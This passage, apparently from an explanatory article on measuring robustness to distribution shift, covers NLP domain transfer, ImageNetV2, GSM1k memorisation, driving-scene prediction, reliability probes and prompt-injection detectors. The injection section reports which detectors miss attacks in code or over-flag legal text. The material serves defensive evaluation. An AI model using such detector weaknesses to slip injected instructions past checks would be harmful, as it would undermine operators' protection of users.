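| Judging sentiment | 95.8 | 92.8 | 3.0 | 13.9 | 19.8 |
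| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 89.3 | 87.8 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Answering questions | 82.0 | 81.7 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing questions | 77.4 | 77.2 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 1.2 |

Differences in difficulty between domains can't explain the average drop, because every domain serves equally often as source and target. The 23.9-point drop on the first task therefore comes from training on the wrong domain. For writing questions, training on the wrong domain barely lowers performance on average, and the largest source drop occurs mostly because the target domain is harder.

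Calderon and colleagues conclude that a harder target often explains a large source drop. They give no single figure for how often, but differences in difficulty accounted for 27% to 96% of the variance in the source drop for fine-tuned models, depending on the task, and 71% to 99% for few-shot models. The same differences accounted for 2% to 60% of the variance in the target drop across both kinds of model.

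The source drop is the target drop plus the difference in difficulty, so difficulty explains nearly all the variance in the source drop whenever the target drop is roughly constant. If every shift had a target drop of 20 points, difficulty would explain all of the variance but wouldn't account for those 20 points. Calderon and colleagues warn that a strong relationship of this kind doesn't mean the target drop is zero.

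They also counted how often each drop was positive or negative. For fine-tuned models, both drops were positive in more than half of the shifts in most tasks, so the model lost points and also did worse than a target-trained copy. Shifts with a positive source drop and a negative target drop, where difficulty could explain the entire loss, were less frequent and appeared in only half of the tasks. In many shifts the signs were reversed. The model gained points because the target was easier, but a target-trained copy would have gained more. A small or negative source drop can therefore hide a lack of robustness.

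Many robustness tests choose only hard targets, which exaggerates the problem. Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with three invented domains and the six shifts between them. The source drop averages 2.5 points over all six shifts, but 15 points over the three shifts to a harder domain. The target drop for those three averages only 1.7 points.

Shifted scores (ST) also followed the target's difficulty (TT) more closely than the original score (SS). On the sentence-pair task, ST for fine-tuned models had a rank correlation of 0.82 with TT and −0.28 with SS. This is compatible with the trend lines on which original accuracy predicts shifted accuracy well, because those lines compare many models on one shift, whereas these correlations compare many shifts for one model.

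### Small drops from few-shot models

Calderon and colleagues report that few-shot models are more robust than fine-tuned ones. The next table compares GPT-4, given four examples, with the best fine-tuned model for each task, on the same test items from three domains.

| Task | GPT-4, same domain | GPT-4, other domain | Fine-tuned, same domain | Fine-tuned, other domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment | 95.2 | 94.7 | 95.5 | 91.7 |
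| Summarising posts | 64.1 | 64.0 | 63.2 | 62.0 |
| Finding opinions about product features | 51.0 | 47.9 | 74.4 | 47.2 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 87.0 | 86.0 | 91.0 | 89.0 |
| Writing titles | 58.0 | 57.9 | 65.1 | 63.2 |

GPT-4's score drops less than the fine-tuned model's on all five tasks, but for different reasons. On sentiment, the two models start almost level and GPT-4 ends 3 points ahead, so its advantage is real. On product features, GPT-4's drop is 24.1 points smaller, but 23.4 of those points come from its lower starting score. On sentence pairs and titles, GPT-4 scores lower than the fine-tuned model both before and after the shift.

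The few-shot design also makes a small drop likely. Four examples have a limited effect on a model's behaviour, and a model whose answers did not depend on them would have an average drop of zero, regardless of its accuracy. The difference in drop between GPT-4 and a fine-tuned model therefore reflects both robustness and how much each model uses the source data.

Weaker models didn't always have smaller drops. In question answering, the small model DistilBERT averaged 55.9 within a domain and lost 0.75 points in other domains, while RoBERTa-L averaged 82.0 and lost 0.29.

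### Three reference scores

*WILDS*, a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals and new cameras, offers a choice of reference for the shifted score. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) distinguish three comparisons:

- **Train-to-train** uses the source-trained model's score on source data, which gives the source drop. It needs no target data for training, but it can't tell a harder target from a poorly prepared model.
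- **Test-to-test** uses a target-trained model's score on target data, which gives the target drop. The test items stay the same, so their difficulty cancels out.
- **Mixed-to-test** uses a model trained on a mixture of source and target data and tested on the target. The test items again stay the same, and the mixture needs fewer target labels.

Training the reference on a mixture of source and target data helps when target data are scarce. Suppose a park agency has 100,000 labelled pictures from old cameras and 2,000 from new ones. A classifier trained on the 2,000 alone might do worse on pictures from the new cameras than one trained on the 100,000. The target drop would then be negative, but only because the reference had too little training data. Training on 98,000 old pictures and the 2,000 new ones keeps the total at 100,000 and gives a stronger reference. The target drop then depends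 on the proportions of the mixture, since a larger share of new pictures would probably raise the reference score.

### Estimating difficulty without retraining

Another way to find out whether one test set is harder is to give both to people. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar et al., 2020), five trained people sorted pictures from ImageNet and ImageNetV2 into the 1,000 classes. They were equally accurate on both sets, while every model was less accurate on ImageNetV2. If human accuracy is a fair measure of difficulty, the models' drop isn't due to harder pictures.

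But human accuracy is a rather insensitive measure of difficulty here. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that the best of the five people scored 97.4% on 1,000 ImageNet pictures when any correct label counted. When accuracy is near 100%, a moderate increase in difficulty lowers it only slightly. Different things are also hard for people and for models. The same person scored 99.0% on objects and 95.4% on animals and other organisms. The two models in the comparison scored higher than this person overall but slightly lower on objects.

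The labels may matter as well. Many pictures show several things, but the usual score accepts only one label. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024), 315 models lost roughly 6% to 14% on ImageNetV2 by the usual score, and the drop shrank noticeably when any valid label counted. The paper attributes the drop largely to the scoring, which seems too strong a conclusion because Shankar and colleagues also accepted any valid label and still found a drop for every model.

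Engstrom and colleagues identified a different problem in 2020. Recht and colleagues had matched the new pictures to the old ones by the share of workers who selected them, but with only a few workers per picture, that share is partly luck. Anzaku (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, summarises the problem as a statistical bias in the standard approach to replicating a dataset.

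An invented example shows how luck makes the new set harder. Suppose 90% of all possible workers would select a clear picture and 60% would select a doubtful one. Suppose also that 80% of the original pictures are clear and only 40% of the new candidates are. If we match the two sets by keeping only pictures that exactly 8 of 10 workers selected, 86% of the original pictures kept are clear, compared with 52% of the new ones. Both sets have the same observed selection rate, but more of the new pictures are doubtful ones that happened to get a favourable group of workers.

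Engstrom and colleagues estimated that, after correcting for this bias, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. This can be consistent with the human results, because careful, trained people may recognise an object that hurried workers often miss and a model gets wrong. The human scores show that most of the pictures were recognisable, but the correction suggests that they were less clear than the originals.

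### A fresh copy of a mathematics test

A model's original score can be misleadingly high because the model has memorized test questions from its training data. To test for this, Scale AI created GSM1k in 2024, a set of new school math problems designed to match those in GSM8K, an older and widely used test. Several model families scored lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time scored about the same on both sets. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops.

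Suppose a model can solve a share *t* of such problems and has memorised the answers to a random share *m* of the old ones. Then

original score = m + (1 − m)t

drop = m(1 − t)

If a model has memorised a fifth of the problems on an old test and can solve 50% without memorisation, it scores 60% on the old test and 50% on a new one, a drop of 10 points. A model that has memorised the same share but can solve 90% scores 92% on the old test and drops only 2 points. Memorisation adds less to the stronger model's score because that model could already solve most of the memorised problems. A strong model's small drop on a new test is therefore only weak evidence that it memorised little. Neither drop measures robustness to distribution shift, because the new problems are of the same kind and no harder.

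### Driving scenes with a control

Navarro and colleagues used existing data to create shifts for systems that predict where a vehicle will go. They divided about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's driving data in several ways, always with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. In one division, they held out the scenes with the most background road users, meaning those that human annotators judged irrelevant to the car's behaviour. In two others, they held out the riskiest scenes and those with unusual road layouts. They also divided the scenes at random as a control.

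The main error measure, BrierFDE, is the distance between the path's predicted and actual endpoints, plus a penalty if the system gave its best prediction a low probability. Under the random division, BrierFDE differed by at most about 1% between validation and test for each of the five predictors, so larger differences under the other divisions are unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

For the first shift, Navarro and colleagues also removed the background road users from the held-out scenes. The naive predictor's error rose by 11.4%, from 12.02 to 13.40, and Wayformer's rose by 20.2%, from 2.90 to 3.49. The naive predictor had the smaller percentage increase but the larger absolute increase, 1.38 compared with 0.59. Its error was four times as high as Wayformer's before the shift and remained far higher afterward.

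The naive predictor never receives information about other road users, so removing them can't affect it. Its extra error must come from something else, most likely that crowded scenes are harder to predict. Part of Wayformer's extra error may have the same source. Testing Wayformer on the held-out scenes before and after the removal would separate the effect of the removal from the effect of harder scenes.

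Navarro and colleagues condense their results into two scores, both based on ratios:

ratio = reference error / predictor's error

The **quality** score compares a predictor's error with that of the naive predictor, and the **stability** score compares it with the same predictor's own error under the random division. Each score is the geometric mean of the ratios on familiar (validation) scenes and held-out scenes, averaged over five error measures. A score above 1 is better than the reference. The table averages the published scores over the three shifts.

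| Predictor | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The weakest predictor has the best stability, which is the problem the quality score is meant to reveal. Its lead in stability comes entirely from the road-layout test, where its errors on both familiar and held-out scenes were lower than under the random division. The scenes may have been easier for it, or that training run may have gone unusually well. Navarro and colleagues trained each predictor only once per division, so stability differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance.

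Combining familiar and held-out scenes in one score can also hide a loss. Wayformer's BrierFDE was 9.8% higher on the held-out risky scenes than on the familiar ones, yet its stability score was 1.033, as if the shift had helped. Recalculating the score separately gives 1.08 for the familiar scenes and 0.99 for the held-out ones. Removing the risky scenes probably made the remaining ones easier, and this gain outweighed the loss. A predictor whose errors halved on familiar scenes and doubled on held-out ones would score exactly 1. Reporting the two ratios separately would reveal such losses.

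Even the separate held-out ratio isn't a target drop, because the reference error comes from different scenes. Measuring a target drop would require a predictor trained on similar risky scenes and tested on the same held-out ones.

### Probes that depend on their training data

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, studied probes, which are small monitoring models that use a language model's internal activity to estimate whether its answer is reliable. They kept the test sets fixed and changed the probes' training data, always using 1,800 examples. The fall in performance from matching to non-matching training data is therefore a target drop.

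The score is 1 for a perfect ranking of answers by reliability and 0 for a random one. The table gives average scores over three test sets, with short answers from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Matching data | Mixture of nine other datasets | One dataset from another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Uhead, two layers | 0.63 | 0.15 | −0.36 |
| SATMD | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
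| Answer probability, no training | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

SAPLMA and Uhead score equally when the training and test data match, so SAPLMA's smaller losses than Uhead's can't come from a lower starting score. SATMD loses nothing when trained on the mixture and 0.15 when trained on another task, which is half of SAPLMA's loss, but SAPLMA scores higher in every condition.

The last method uses the probability that the language model assigns to its own answer. It needs no training, so its target drop is zero by construction, however well it works. On short answers, it is the best of the four methods under both shifts. On long answers, it scores −0.01 and is useless.

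Stacey and colleagues trained probes, which are simple linear models, on Llama's internal activity for each dataset separately. The estimates still tracked correctness, so unsuitable test questions don't explain the probes' failures. For the quiz questions in TriviaQA, the rank correlation was 0.54 with matching training data and 0.27 with data from another task. For the medical questions in PubMedQA, it fell from 0.35 to −0.09. Llama's activity contains information about correctness on each dataset, but the relationship seems to change between datasets. Stacey and colleagues caution that their training sets also differ in variety, answer length and difficulty, so the results don't isolate one kind of shift.

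### Missed attacks and false alarms

A single score can combine errors that respond differently to a shift. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested detectors for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text given to a language model. They trained some on general text and tested them on specialised fields, using 250 attacks and 250 harmless prompts per field. The table shows results for DistilBERT, averaged over five training runs, and for a much simpler detector based on word frequencies.

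| Detector | Field | Missed attacks (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Code | 56.5 | 2.9 |
| DistilBERT | Law | 0.8 | 25.4 |
| Word frequencies | Code | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| Word frequencies | Law | 3.2 | 25.2 |

In code, DistilBERT misses more than half of the attacks but rarely raises a false alarm. In law, it catches nearly all attacks but blocks about a quarter of the harmless prompts, though that figure varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 19.8 points. Operators of a legal service and a coding assistant would need different remedies, and they couldn't identify the right one from the overall drop alone.

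Shire and Kim didn't train detectors on the specialised fields, so the target drop can't be calculated. But the simpler detector provides a partial check on difficulty. It was trained on the same data as DistilBERT and caught 91.6% of the attacks in code, so those attacks are not inherently hard to recognise. Its F1 was lower than DistilBERT's on the original test (0.966 against 0.983) but higher across the specialised fields (0.951 against 0.889), so its smaller drop reflects better performance under this shift.

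Judging robustness by missed attacks alone would reward a detector that flags almost everything. DeBERTa-PI, a publicly available detector, caught 94.4% of ordinary attacks and 97.0% of attacks disguised with altered characters, but it also flagged 80.4% of harmless prompts about security and similar topics. When Shire and Kim changed the format of harmless prompts, for instance by wrapping them in computer code, DeBERTa-PI flagged every one.

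### Labels, retraining and weak references

Comparing several domains takes much more work than an ordinary test. With six domains, a researcher must train each model six times and calculate 36 scores to cover the 30 possible shifts. Calderon and colleagues limited their few-shot tests to three domains and 600 examples per task because of the cost. Stacey and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes, which took over 10,000 GPU hours.

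Measuring the target drop also requires enough labelled target data to train a model. An operator who has that data would usually train on it and use the resulting model. Estimating the shifted score requires only a labelled test sample, so an operator choosing between two existing systems doesn't need to train copies of them on target data. Those copies are more useful to researchers who want to know why one system's score drops more than another's.

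A poor reference can make an ordinary model look robust. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that learns elementary mathematics and is then tested on graduate problems, a few of which are easy. A copy trained only on graduate problems might learn so little that it failed even the easy ones. The elementary model would then have a negative target drop without being good at graduate mathematics. One way to check for this is to add target training data. If the target-trained copy keeps improving, the earlier target drop was too small.
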